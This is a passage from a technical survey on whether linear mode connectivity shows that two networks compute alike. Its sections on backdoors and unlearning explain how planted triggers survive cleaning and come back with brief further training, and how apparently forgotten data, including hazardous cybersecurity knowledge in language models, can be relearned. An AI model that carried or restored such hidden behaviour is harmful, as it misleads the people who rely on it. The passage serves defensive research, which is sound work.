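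*SWEET* (2026) looks for shortcuts that a language model already uses when it reasons. It adds irrelevant information to problems without changing the correct answers, and keeps the pairs where the model solves the original but fails on the altered version. It uses these pairs to identify the neurons and attention heads associated with the mistakes, then edits the weights to suppress their contributions. The original and edited models differ in a known way, so they would be a good pair for measuring the loss on the line between their weights. If the edit succeeded and there was no barrier on that line, this would show that a language model, too, can lose a shortcut while remaining linearly connected to its old weights.

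## Does the same geometry appear with backdoors and unlearned data?

Planted cues are useful because researchers know exactly what a network should stop using. Two practical problems, backdoors and machine unlearning, share this advantage. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a network during training. The network works normally until the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it gives the label the attacker chose. Machine unlearning means changing a trained network so that some of its training data no longer influence it, for example because someone has asked for their photographs to be deleted.

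Each problem also has a way to check the result. For backdoors, researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered images that get the attacker's label. For unlearning, they compare the network with one retrained from scratch without the data in question. Retraining takes too much compute for most large models, but it is easy for small image classifiers.

### Repairing a network with a curved path

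Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, tried to repair backdoored networks by training a quadratic path between two of them on a small number of clean images. The networks at both ends still had the backdoor, but most of those in between resisted the trigger and classified ordinary images well.

The table compares a network near one end of the path with a network fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the same clean images. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

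| Dataset | Clean images used | Method | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | Path | 88% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | Fine-tuning | 84% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | Path | 63% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | Fine-tuning | 46% | 2.8% |
| SVHN | 250 | Path | 89% | 4.3% |
| SVHN | 250 | Fine-tuning | 89% | 63% |

The CIFAR-10 network is at t = 0.1, where 81% of each weight comes from the first backdoored network, 18% from the trained bend and 1% from the second backdoored network. A fairly small contribution from the bend was therefore enough to disable the backdoor. Random noise reduced clean accuracy to between 21% and 24% but left the attack success rate above 90%.

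Training set the path's bend using only one kind of image, as it did for the quadratic paths between cue and no-cue networks, so it did not push the networks in the middle of the path to keep responding to the trigger.

Zhao and colleagues also connected an ordinary network with a path to one trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input. The loss along the path had no barrier on unaltered images but a clear one on maliciously altered images. As with counterfactual datasets, whether a barrier appears depends on the images used to measure the loss.

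If only one backdoored network is available, the user can fine-tune a copy on clean images and connect the two. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this version in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*. The path method brought the attack success rate below 15% in only 2 of 32 combinations of dataset, backdoor type and share of altered training images, and in one of those two the backdoor had hardly worked to begin with. Peng and colleagues explain that a backdoored network and its lightly fine-tuned copy lie in the same basin, so the networks between them keep the backdoor.

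Their remedy starts by reordering the neurons in a copy of the backdoored network so that they match the original's as badly as possible. The copy computes the same function, backdoor included, but lies in a different basin. A quadratic path between the two, trained on clean images, then passes through networks that do badly on triggered images. After realignment, a second path back to the original recovers some of the lost accuracy. Three rounds of this procedure brought the attack success rate below 15% in all 32 cases. On ImageNet100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy on clean images typically fell from about 84% to between 76% and 80%.

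Peng and colleagues support the method with a theorem, but the theorem shows only that misalignment raises an upper bound on the loss along the path. A higher upper bound doesn't guarantee that the loss on triggered images rises, so the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

### Cleaned networks that relapse

A backdoor can remain in a network even when the attack success rate is low. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether brief further training on data containing the trigger restored the backdoor in cleaned networks. They compared five existing cleaning methods with "exact purification", which fine-tunes the network on images that contain the real trigger but have correct labels. Defenders can't normally do this because they don't know the trigger, but it provides a benchmark for thorough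 removal.

These are the attack success rates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over four types of backdoor. Before cleaning, the average was 99.1%.

| Method | After cleaning | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| ANP (removes suspicious neurons) | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU (fine-tuning) | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST (fine-tuning) | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI (reconstructs the trigger, then fine-tunes) | 1.5% | 92.1% |
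| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Network that never had a backdoor | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The methods looked equally successful right after cleaning. With further training, the backdoor returned almost completely in networks cleaned by the five existing methods, while networks cleaned by exact purification behaved like ones that had never had a backdoor.

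Min and colleagues then examined the straight line from the backdoored network (t = 0) to each cleaned one (t = 1). They measured "backdoor error", the share of triggered images that do not get the attacker's label. This error rose steeply along every line, and they concluded that the backdoored and cleaned networks lie in separate basins.

This finding is weaker than it sounds, because backdoor error must rise somewhere on any path from a backdoored network, where it is near 0%, to a cleaned one, where it is near 100%. The rise only confirms that the cleaning lowered the attack success rate, which was already known.

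The position of the rise is more informative. On the path from the exactly purified network back to the backdoored one, the attack success rate stayed at 2% or less well past the halfway point. Backdoor error remained high until more than 80% of each weight came from the backdoored network. With the other methods, the attack success rate climbed above 20% much sooner. Those methods had apparently left their networks just inside the safe region, where a short step back restored the backdoor.

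Backdoor error also didn't dip along the line from each relapsing network to the exactly purified one. By the usual interpretation, all these networks share a basin, but only the exactly purified one resists the return of the backdoor.

This analysis doesn't account for the lengths of the lines, which may differ, because t measures only a fraction of each line. If exact purification also moves the network a greater absolute distance, that could explain part of its resistance.

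### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues designed Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) to push a network deeper into the safe region. It needs a small set of clean images and some images with a reconstructed trigger, which the BTI method supplies. All of these images have correct labels. If θ₀ is the backdoored network and θ the network under repair, PAM minimizes

L(θ + ρ · (θ₀ − θ)/‖θ₀ − θ‖),

where ρ is the length of a step toward the backdoored network. Each update works as follows:

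1. Find the direction from the current network back to the backdoored one.
2. Take a step of length ρ in that direction to get an intermediate network.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the intermediate network.
4. Apply that gradient to the current network.

The intermediate network still responds to the trigger more than the current one does, so its gradient keeps correcting the current network even after that network starts classifying triggered images correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning stops improving at that point because its loss is already low. At the start, θ equals θ₀ and the formula is undefined, so the first step has to be handled separately.

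PAM and CBFT both use networks on the line to the old weights. CBFT raises the loss of these networks on the original training images, whereas PAM lowers the loss of one of them on correctly labelled images. PAM is meant to make the network safe even after a partial return to its old weights. When Min and colleagues write that PAM raises the "error barrier", they mean that the attack fails along more of the line.

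The PAM results are also better evidence than the CBFT results that the line matters. BTI and PAM use the same reconstructed triggers, yet further training brought the attack success rate to 92.1% with BTI and only 4.6% with PAM. Increasing ρ also made networks more resistant but slightly lowered their clean accuracy. Testing steps of the same length in random directions would still be useful for finding out whether the direction toward the backdoored network is special.

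PAM reduced clean accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7% in the experiment shown in the table. Min and colleagues say the average attack success rate after further training was below 4.5% on all three datasets, but their figure for Tiny-ImageNet is 7.5%, and one type of backdoor recovered to 14.3% there. On CIFAR-10 they also used different values of ρ for different types of backdoor, but a defender wouldn't know which type was present. They recommend choosing ρ by checking that clean accuracy stays above a threshold, and report that results change little once ρ exceeds 0.3.

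### Forgotten images that come back

Unlearning can be reversed in a similar way, even without showing the network the forgotten data again. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, then used published unlearning methods to try to make them forget 500 images. In the main experiment these were unusual pictures of aeroplanes, which make a better test because a good classifier recognizes typical aeroplanes even if they weren't in the training set.

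A network retrained without the 500 images classified just under half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods reached about the same accuracy, so they seemed to have worked. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned networks on the retained images alone. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose from around 50% to nearly 100%, while the retrained network's accuracy didn't change. The unlearned networks can't have learned to recognize the forgotten images from the retained ones, so they must have kept some information about the forgotten images.

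The retained images seem to be particularly good at reviving that trace. When Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned on new images from the test set instead, the recovery was somewhat weaker.

A common privacy test, which tries to tell whether a network saw an image during training, did not detect the problem. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test was right 52.2% of the time on the retrained network and 51.6% on a network unlearned with the SCRUB method, which was among the most vulnerable to relapse. Siddiqui and colleagues note that this was a simple version of the test and that a more sophisticated one might do better.

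### Distance, barriers and another test of CBFT

Two properties of the weights helped to predict which networks would relapse. The first was how far unlearning had moved them from the original network's weights. Vulnerable methods had barely moved them, and more resistant methods had moved them further. The second was linear mode connectivity with the original network. There was no barrier between the original and the network unlearned with SCRUB, but there were barriers between the original and the retrained network, and between the original and the networks produced by two methods that offered some resistance.

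Siddiqui and colleagues used these observations to build three unlearning methods:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retained images.
- Weight Dist Reg fine-tunes on the retained images while rewarding distance from the original weights.
- The third is CBFT, taken directly from Lubana and colleagues in a simplified form.

The simplified CBFT drops the invariance term. It raises the loss at the midpoint between the old and new networks, on both retained and forgotten images, while keeping the new network's loss on retained images low. The other two methods also aim to separate the networks but don't use CBFT's objective.

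On CIFAR-10, CBFT produced a larger barrier than the other methods but moved the weights only a short distance, and it resisted relapse less well than Weight Distortion or Weight Dist Reg. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance predicts resistance more reliably than barrier size does. On CIFAR-100, however, CBFT was significantly resistant, so the comparison may depend on the dataset.

This experiment is close to the control missing from Lubana and colleagues' work. It creates a barrier while requiring the new network to do well on the retained images, so the network can't easily produce the barrier by doing worse on them. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that a barrier made this way does not remove what the network had learned. The evidence is indirect because the experiment measures memory of particular images rather than reliance on a cue.

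Moving the weights further also has a drawback, as the most resistant methods had the lowest accuracy on test images. The next table shows the results on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, before and after fine-tuning on the retained images.

| Method | Forgotten images, before | Forgotten images, after | Test images, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 67.5% | 63.5% | 86.4% |
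| SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% | 86.5% |
| Weight Distortion | 74.0% | 78.9% | 84.7% |
| Weight Dist Reg | 84.4% | 73.9% | 84.3% |

Neither of the new methods matched the retrained network, although both ended up closer to it than SCRUB did. Weight Dist Reg also depends on its settings, and it became vulnerable to relapse when Siddiqui and colleagues reused their ResNet-18 settings for a ResNet-34.

Weight Distortion was the more practical of the two on CIFAR-10 because it needed only one pass of fine-tuning. Accuracy on the forgotten images was 43.5% after that pass and rose to 61.1% after the attempt to restore it. Fine-tuning with strong weight decay needed a hundred passes to reach a comparable result, and retraining from scratch might take no more compute than that.

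### Which weights changed

Distance is also a crude measure. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested it on language models, where many large changes to the weights are irrelevant. They added random noise to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model until its distance from the original was 404, about the same as the 443 for a successfully unlearned version. The noisy model still answered 56.2% of a set of questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge correctly, compared with 58.3% before. The noise had removed almost none of the knowledge, so further training had little to restore. A measure based on distance alone would still have rated this model as highly resistant to relearning.

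Weight Distortion succeeds even though it also begins with noise. The difference may be that it then rebuilds the network using only the retained images, while the Qwen model kept working well enough that it needed no rebuilding.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues propose a measure of where the weights changed, called the forget-retain alignment gap. Suppose a weight W multiplies the output of some neuron, and the typical strength of that output is f on the data to be forgotten and r on the retained data. The weight's importance to the two kinds of data is then

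F = |W| · f/r and R = |W| · r/f,

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If D is the list of squared weight changes, the gap is

cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The gap is high when unlearning has mostly changed weights that matter for the forgotten data and spared those that matter for the rest.

For example, take two weights of 1. The first receives an output of strength 4 on forgotten data and 1 on retained data, and the second receives the reverse. Then F is (4, 0.25) and R is (0.25, 4). These three changes all have a length of 1:

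| Change to the two weights | Distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.94 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −0.94 |

The gap should be linked to relapse for much the same reason that fine-tuning on clean images can leave a box-detecting neuron intact. If a neuron is inactive on the retained data, training on those data can't change its outgoing weights, so any change that unlearning made to them will remain. The argument is weaker if further training includes some of the forgotten data, because those neurons then become active again.

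Even in that harder case, the gap predicted relapse better than distance did. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues compared 30 versions of two Llama models, each version trained to forget invented facts. The rank correlation with the amount of forgotten text that returned was −0.78 for the gap and −0.36 for distance. When they excluded the models made with their own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. The gap mainly separates methods that change a few selected weights from those that change all weights a little. It is much worse at ranking methods of the second kind against each other.

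The paper's method sets selected weights to zero. On the smaller Llama model, one version left the model about as useful as an older pruning method did (0.517 versus 0.513 on a combined score). It moved the weights less (81 versus 121), yet less of the forgotten text came back. On the Qwen model, the method reduced accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and further training did not raise it. But the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also fell, from 78.8% to 66.8%.

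### Different privacy within one basin

In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri studied paths between pairs of unlearned models. They required the loss to stay low on the retained data and high on the forgotten data, so a barrier on the forgotten data is a sudden drop in the loss. Such smooth paths were common. Recall of the forgotten articles and performance on the retained material barely changed along one quadratic path between two models that had unlearned news articles. But a measure of privacy leakage, which should be close to zero, swung between −100 and +100. Some models on the path would therefore leak far more about their training data than others, and recall and performance would not show which ones.

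Cheng and Amiri also examined the straight line from an original model to its unlearned version. Models along the line behaved much like the original for much of the way, and then forgetting set in over a short stretch. Word-for-word recall faded before the underlying knowledge did. The late onset of forgetting resembles what happened with the cleaned networks that stopped just inside the safe region, although Cheng and Amiri did not test whether it predicts relapse.

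They found that averaging models along a path between two unlearned models made the result more resistant to relearning. They attribute this to a smoother loss around the averaged model, and the method is not designed to create a barrier.

Most unlearned models were not linearly connected to a retrained one on measures of forgetting. Cheng and Amiri infer that unlearning usually works by a different mechanism from retraining, with one method, NPO, as the exception. Another of their comparisons casts doubt on this kind of inference. On knowledge of the forgotten material, models unlearned by gradient ascent (which raises the loss on the data to be forgotten) connected smoothly to those from every other method, but models from NPO and the closely related SimNPO did not connect smoothly to each other. If a smooth connection meant a shared mechanism, NPO and SimNPO would each share one with gradient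 ascent, and therefore with each other.

### Is a barrier necessary or sufficient for removal?

A barrier between an unlearned network and the original is not sufficient to prevent relapse. Suppose we reorder the neurons of an unlearned network that relapses, as Peng and colleagues did with their backdoored network. The reordered copy will usually be far from the original network and separated from it by a barrier. But standard training methods treat all neurons alike, so if the copy and the unlearned network are trained on the same batches of data, they will change in the same way and relapse at exactly the same speed.

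Aligning the neurons first would expose this trick. But the CBFT result on CIFAR-10 suggests that even after alignment, a barrier wouldn't be enough to show that two networks use different mechanisms, because the networks in that experiment probably had few neurons to realign.

Other changes that preserve the function are harder to assess. *WARP* (2025) uses them as additional protection for unlearned models. For example, making one layer's weights larger and the next layer's smaller can change the gradients without changing the output. That could slow a relapse without removing anything from the network.

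A barrier is also not always necessary for removing the influence of training data. Logistic regression amounts to a network with only a last layer, so no barrier can arise, as with last-layer retraining. Retraining it without some of the data still removes that data's influence completely.

The question is harder to settle for deep networks. In Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments, the methods that relapsed were those that left the network linearly connected to the original, with no barrier between them. But the barrier between the original and the retrained network is weak evidence that removal requires one. Neyshabur and colleagues found barriers between networks that learned the same task from the same random starting weights, so there would probably have been a barrier even if the network had been retrained on all the data.

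## Can connectivity serve as a test that two models compute the same way?

A test based on Conjecture 1 can be wrong in two ways about whether two networks work alike. The test is to measure the loss on the line between them and conclude that they work differently if there is a barrier, and alike if there is none.

| | Same mechanism | Different mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | **False alarm.** Two copies of one network with their neurons in different orders | **Correct.** The K = 0 and K = 4 networks after reordering |
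| No barrier | **Correct.** Two K = 4 networks after reordering | **Miss.** Two single neurons that read different attributes, on data where the attributes always agree |

Which error matters more depends on the purpose. Someone searching a large collection of models for hidden differences can tolerate some false alarms, but someone who wants to certify that a cheaper model works like the one it replaces can't tolerate misses. The conjecture, if true, would rule out false alarms once every symmetry of the architecture is accounted for, but it wouldn't rule out misses.

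"Mechanism" is still defined by behaviour here. The test is even less able to show that two networks share a circuit, because one network can contain many valid circuits for the same behaviour.

### Barriers between networks that agree

The clearest candidate for a false alarm comes from number theory. An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 small transformers, differing only in random seed, to read 128 numbers computed from a curve and decide whether its rank was 0 or 1.

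Konda then measured accuracy at 21 points on the straight line between each pair of transformers. The least accurate network on each line fell 18 to 89 percentage points short of perfect accuracy, with an average shortfall of 56 points. None of the 1,225 pairs was linearly mode connected, yet any two transformers gave the same answer on at least 98.8% of the test curves, and the average agreement was 99.2%.

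High agreement partly results from high accuracy. Each transformer is right about 99.1% of the time, so two with unrelated errors would agree on about 98.2% of curves. The observed agreement implies that each network shares roughly half of its errors with the other.

The internal evidence is more persuasive. All 50 transformers attended more to the prime-numbered positions, which determine the rest of the sequence, and all 50 encoded a related mathematical quantity almost equally well. But Konda traced the detailed circuit in only one of them, so the conclusion that all 50 compute the same way is partly an assumption. In the transformer Konda traced, the most important neuron weighted the primes much as a known formula for estimating rank does (correlation 0.95).

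Konda did not align the neurons, and expected large barriers for that reason. The result still shows how little an unaligned barrier is worth. The value of any test result depends on how much more often it occurs when the networks differ than when they match:

odds of a difference after the test = odds before × P(barrier if different) / P(barrier if same).

Finding a barrier multiplies the odds that two models compute differently by the fraction of different pairs that have a barrier, divided by the fraction of matched pairs that have one. If every matched pair has a barrier, as in Konda's experiment, the denominator is 1 and finding a barrier can't raise the odds. If alignment removed the barrier from 80% of matched pairs but only 20% of different ones, a remaining barrier would multiply the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

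### Imperfect matching

Better alignment improves the test more, but neuron matching often aligns networks poorly. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained 20-layer ResNets of several widths on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and aligned them with weight matching. Large barriers remained at the standard width and at twice that width.

Researchers can rarely tell how close a matching is to the best one. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) could check in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* because they tested their method on transformers with four attention heads, which can be put in only 24 orders. The order their method chose ranked between second and fifth by loss barrier on average, depending on the dataset, and its barrier was close to that of the best order. A convolutional layer with 64 filters has too many orders for such a check.

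Neither study measured whether the networks in a pair shared a mechanism. The networks had the same architecture, data and training procedure, so it is reasonable to guess that they did. But the BERT models in Juneja and colleagues' experiments shared all three, as well as their pretrained weights, and still generalized differently.

One partial safeguard is to permute a network's neurons and test whether the matching method can align the permuted copy with the original. Any barrier that remains must be a false alarm, because both copies compute the same way. A method that passes may still fail on two separately trained networks, where the best approximate match may be much harder to find than the exact match that exists in this test.

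### Symmetries beyond reordering

Two transformers that compute the same function can have a loss barrier between them even after their neurons are put in the best possible order. An attention head computes how much one word should attend to another by multiplying a query by a key. A head with a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 behaves identically to one with weights of 6 and 1, because both products are 6. Averaging the two heads gives weights of 4 and 2, whose product is 8.

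In a real head the weights are matrices, and one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the key matrix. Theus and colleagues sort such changes into four classes, each more general than the one before:

- **Permutations** reorder neurons or heads.
- **Semi-permutations** also split a unit into parts. This works for ReLU neurons because relu(z) = relu(0.3z) + relu(0.7z).
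- **Orthogonal transformations** rotate or reflect the residual stream, the channel that carries signals from layer to layer. A common normalization step gives equivalent results either way.
- **Invertible maps** can go between any two linear steps, as in the query and key example.

Their most effective method starts from weight matching and then trains the alignment. It repeatedly picks a network near the middle of the line, computes its loss on the task, and adjusts the alignment to lower that loss. The table gives the barriers between independently trained models, first for small vision transformers on two image datasets and then for small GPT-2 models on a collection of books.

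| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained, residual stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Reordering alone leaves a barrier of 1.58 between the two GPT-2 models, but three quarters of that is an artefact of incomplete alignment. Here too, the shared mechanism is an assumption, because Theus and colleagues compared losses and did not test what the models rely on.

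Softer alignments, which preserve a network's function only approximately, sometimes gave better results. They may be acceptable for merging two models, but using them in a diagnostic test is a mistake because they alter the function of one of the networks being compared.

Using more symmetries to reduce false alarms may also increase misses, because each additional way of rewriting a network is another way for two networks with different mechanisms to connect. These studies did not include pairs with known differences, so they do not show how large the increase is.

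The right set of symmetries depends on the architecture. Sinusoidal encoding, the original way to represent word order in transformers, adds a position signal to the input, and Tran and colleagues prove that this leaves the symmetries of attention unchanged. Rotary encoding, which many current language models use, rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The rotation sits between the query and key matrices, so a change to one can be cancelled by a change to the other only if it commutes with every such rotation. For a 64-dimensional head, this reduces the number of free parameters in the change from 4,096 to 64. An alignment method that ignored this restriction could change what the model computes.

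Tran and colleagues tested their alignment method by resetting parts of trained transformers to random weights and retraining only those parts. For the first attention layer of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, reordering the heads alone left 78% of the loss barrier measured without alignment. Also aligning the weights inside each head left 9%. When they retrained entire models, aligned pairs were connected on small datasets but not on ImageNet or three large text datasets.

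That failure doesn't show that the large models used different mechanisms, since Tran and colleagues did not measure the mechanisms. It doesn't show that no straight path existed, either. Tran and colleagues point out that nobody has characterized all the symmetries of a deep model across its layers. Even with a full list, there is generally no way to certify that a given alignment is the best one.

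### Signals that fade at the midpoint

Even well-matched neurons can produce a barrier for a more mundane reason. Averaging the weights of two matched neurons in the first layer also averages their incoming signals. Suppose each signal has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 across the images, and the correlation between them is r. The averaged signal then has a variance of

(1 + r)/2,

which is less than 1 unless the signals are perfectly correlated. With r = 0.6, the variance is 0.8. If ten layers each shrink it by the same factor and nothing restores the scale, it falls to about 0.11, and the last layers receive signals a third of their normal size. The network fails although it may still carry much of the relevant information.

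Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues named this effect variance collapse in *REPAIR* (2022). Their correction, also called REPAIR, runs some data through the averaged network and rescales each neuron's signal so that its mean and spread match the average of their values in the two original networks. Adding it to neuron alignment reduced the barrier by 90% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and by 74% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Kiss and colleagues credit this work with extending the evidence for linear connectivity to networks with batch normalization and networks without any normalization.

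These pairs, too, were assumed to share a mechanism because they were trained the same way. But the correction separates the part of a barrier caused by weakened signals from the part caused by information lost in averaging. Weak correlation between matched neurons can mean either that the matching is poor or that the networks respond to different features. In both cases, rescaling restores the strength of the signal but not the lost information, so if the barrier disappears, most of it was a problem of scale. The corrected network is no longer exactly on the straight line, so the barrier should be reported both with and without the correction, along with the correlations.

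### Does the choice of optimizer create barriers?

Two networks may also end up in different regions of weight space because they were trained with different algorithms. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW, the standard optimizer for large models, with Muon, a newer one. According to earlier theory, if AdamW converges, no individual weight in the solution exceeds a certain size. Muon instead limits how much each weight matrix can stretch any input.

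They prove, for a network with two ReLU neurons and a specially built dataset, that these preferences can lead to solutions on opposite sides of a barrier. AdamW's solutions and Muon's lie in separate zero-loss regions, and every path between them, including curved ones, reaches a squared-error loss of at least ½.

A simpler dataset of the same kind suggests that this is a correct detection, although it looks like a false alarm caused by the optimizer. Take the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), all labelled 1. Two neurons can fit them by computing either |x₁ + x₂| or |x₁ − x₂|. Each neuron is active on exactly two of the four inputs, and the network can't change which two without getting an input wrong, so no zero-loss path joins the solutions. On the input (1, 1), however, the first network outputs 2 and the second outputs 0. The barrier therefore separates networks that compute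 different functions, even though they agree on all the training inputs, which makes it a correct detection by the behavioural definition.

The optimizer seems to matter less in larger models. Zhang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models and connected them using Theus and colleagues' alignment method. Pairs trained with the same optimizer had loss barriers of 0.18 to 0.45 along a straight line and at most 0.06 along a path with one trained bend. A bent path also connected a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon. These two models had losses of 3.51 and 3.48, and five networks along the path between them had losses of 3.52 to 3.55.

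Besides loss, Zhang and colleagues measured stable rank, which describes how evenly a weight matrix spreads its strength over different directions. It rose steadily from 61 at the AdamW end of the path to 140 at the Muon end, but stayed roughly constant between models trained with the same optimizer. Because stable rank describes only the weights, two models with different stable ranks could still rely on the same features of the text.

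The same-optimizer results also show the need for a threshold. The straight-line barriers of up to 0.45 include those on the three text datasets where Tran and colleagues found no connectivity between fully retrained models. A barrier of 0.45 is small compared with the 4.35 that Theus and colleagues measured without alignment but large compared with the 0.06 on a bent path, and the value alone doesn't show which comparison is right.

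### Flat lines between models that use different features

Cases where the test misses a difference in mechanism are easier to demonstrate, because they only require two networks that behave differently and have no barrier between them. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) studied a pair of networks for which averaging the weights gives a network that outperforms both.

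The first model was CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions and can classify photographs without further training. The second was a copy of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. WiSE-FT, an existing method, averages the weights of the two. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and on other test sets with the same kinds of objects. ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains unusually difficult photographs. The last column gives the average accuracy over these two sets and three others.

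| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 68.3% | 77.6% | 49.8% | 58.1% |
| CLIP after fine-tuning | 81.3% | 65.6% | 36.7% | 53.8% |
| Average of the weights | 81.7% | 78.7% | 52.2% | 63.0% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 13 points and lowered it by about as much on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, so the two models respond to different things. Maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction also differed. The averaged model nevertheless beat both models on all six test sets. It also correctly classified many images that both original models got wrong.

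Lin and colleagues explain such cases with an example in which two models classify dogs, cows and camels. Both models use the animal's shape, but the first also uses the background and the second also uses the fur. The test image shows a dog on grass with brown, camel-like fur. The first model gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and answers "cow". The second gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6, and answers "camel". Averaging the scores gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the answer is "dog", because both models use the shape but only one uses each misleading cue.

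This example averages the networks' outputs, which is usually different from averaging their weights. Lin and colleagues connect the two in a simplified model that selects features and then applies a linear classifier. If the two networks select entirely different features, averaging their weights gives the same predictions as averaging their outputs. If they share some features, averaging the weights gives a shared feature four times the influence of an unshared one, while averaging the outputs gives it twice the influence.

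In one simulation, two models each used two reliable features and three unreliable ones, with no features in common. Under a severe distribution shift, each model was right 86.6% of the time, while the model with their averaged weights was right 97.4% of the time. All three models fit the training data almost perfectly, so a barrier test would not have detected that the original two used different features.

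The CLIP result is weaker evidence for a miss because the model before fine-tuning is not a minimizer on ImageNet, where it is 13 points less accurate than its fine-tuned copy. The table also covers only one point on the line and reports accuracy rather than loss. In addition, the fine-tuned model is so overconfident on unfamiliar images that it has too much influence when the two models are averaged. On ImageNet-A, its average confidence is above 70% but its accuracy is 37%. When Lin and colleagues changed the fine-tuning to reduce this overconfidence, the averaged model's mean accuracy over the shifted sets rose from 63.0% to 64.9%. Performance along the line therefore depends partly on the scale of the models' outputs, whatever features they use.

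On the shifted test sets, the difference between the two models shows up only in the accuracy of the ends. The average of the two models does better than both ends on these unfamiliar images as well, so a test that looks for a barrier at that point would miss the difference.

### When the middle is better than the ends

The usual barrier can't show such an improvement, because it is the largest excess over all t, and the excess at t = 0 is always zero. The barrier is therefore never negative, and a network that improves along the way gets the same score as one that stays the same.

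Lin and colleagues trained pairs of networks on images of digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches, each of which predicted the digit during training. The two networks learned to rely on different patches. When the patches became unreliable, the networks scored about 71% and 72%, and averaging their outputs raised the score to 78.6%. When every patch repeated the same cue, both networks had to use that cue, and averaging did not help. The experiment averaged outputs rather than weights, but it suggests that a gain from combining two models is a sign that they rely on different features.

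Kiss and colleagues found small gains from averaging weights. On CIFAR-10, moving a very wide ResNet a tenth of the way toward an aligned partner raised its accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving it the same distance in a random direction made no difference, so the gain depended on the partner's weights. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that networks on the bent path between AdamW and Muon models did better on unfamiliar text than the weighted average of the ends. Neither study compared the features that the two ends use. A gain along the path is a reason to check whether those features differ, but it can't establish that they do.

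### Shared history

The average of CLIP and its fine-tuned copy probably works because the copy started from CLIP's weights. Yao and colleagues observe that shared early training makes a straight low-loss path easier to find. The absence of a loss barrier on the straight path between two such models may therefore reflect their common origin, even if later training gave them different mechanisms.

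*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* interpolates smoothly between the weights of an instruction-following language model and those of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The two models visibly differ, at least in how they arrive at an answer, so a smooth line between models doesn't imply that they share a mechanism. Whether these two count as dissimilar under Lubana and colleagues' definition depends on the interventions, and smooth interpolation doesn't settle it.

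### What a layer-by-layer comparison adds

A flat loss curve shows only that the networks on the line keep getting the right answers. In principle, the one in the middle could do so in some third way that neither end uses. It can't if averaging the weights also blends the features in every layer, which Zhou and colleagues found to be the usual case when there is no barrier. They call this stronger condition layerwise linear feature connectivity. If h_A and h_B are the activations of networks A and B in some layer on a given input, and h_t are those of the network at point t on the line, the condition is

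c · h_t = (1−t)h_A + t·h_B for some positive number c,

in every layer and for every input. The factor c allows the blended features to differ in overall strength.

Unlike measuring the loss, checking the condition requires no labels and can identify the first layer where the averaged network departs from the blend. The condition also helps explain why the output stays correct. If it holds all the way to the final scores and both ends rank the right class first, every network between them does too.

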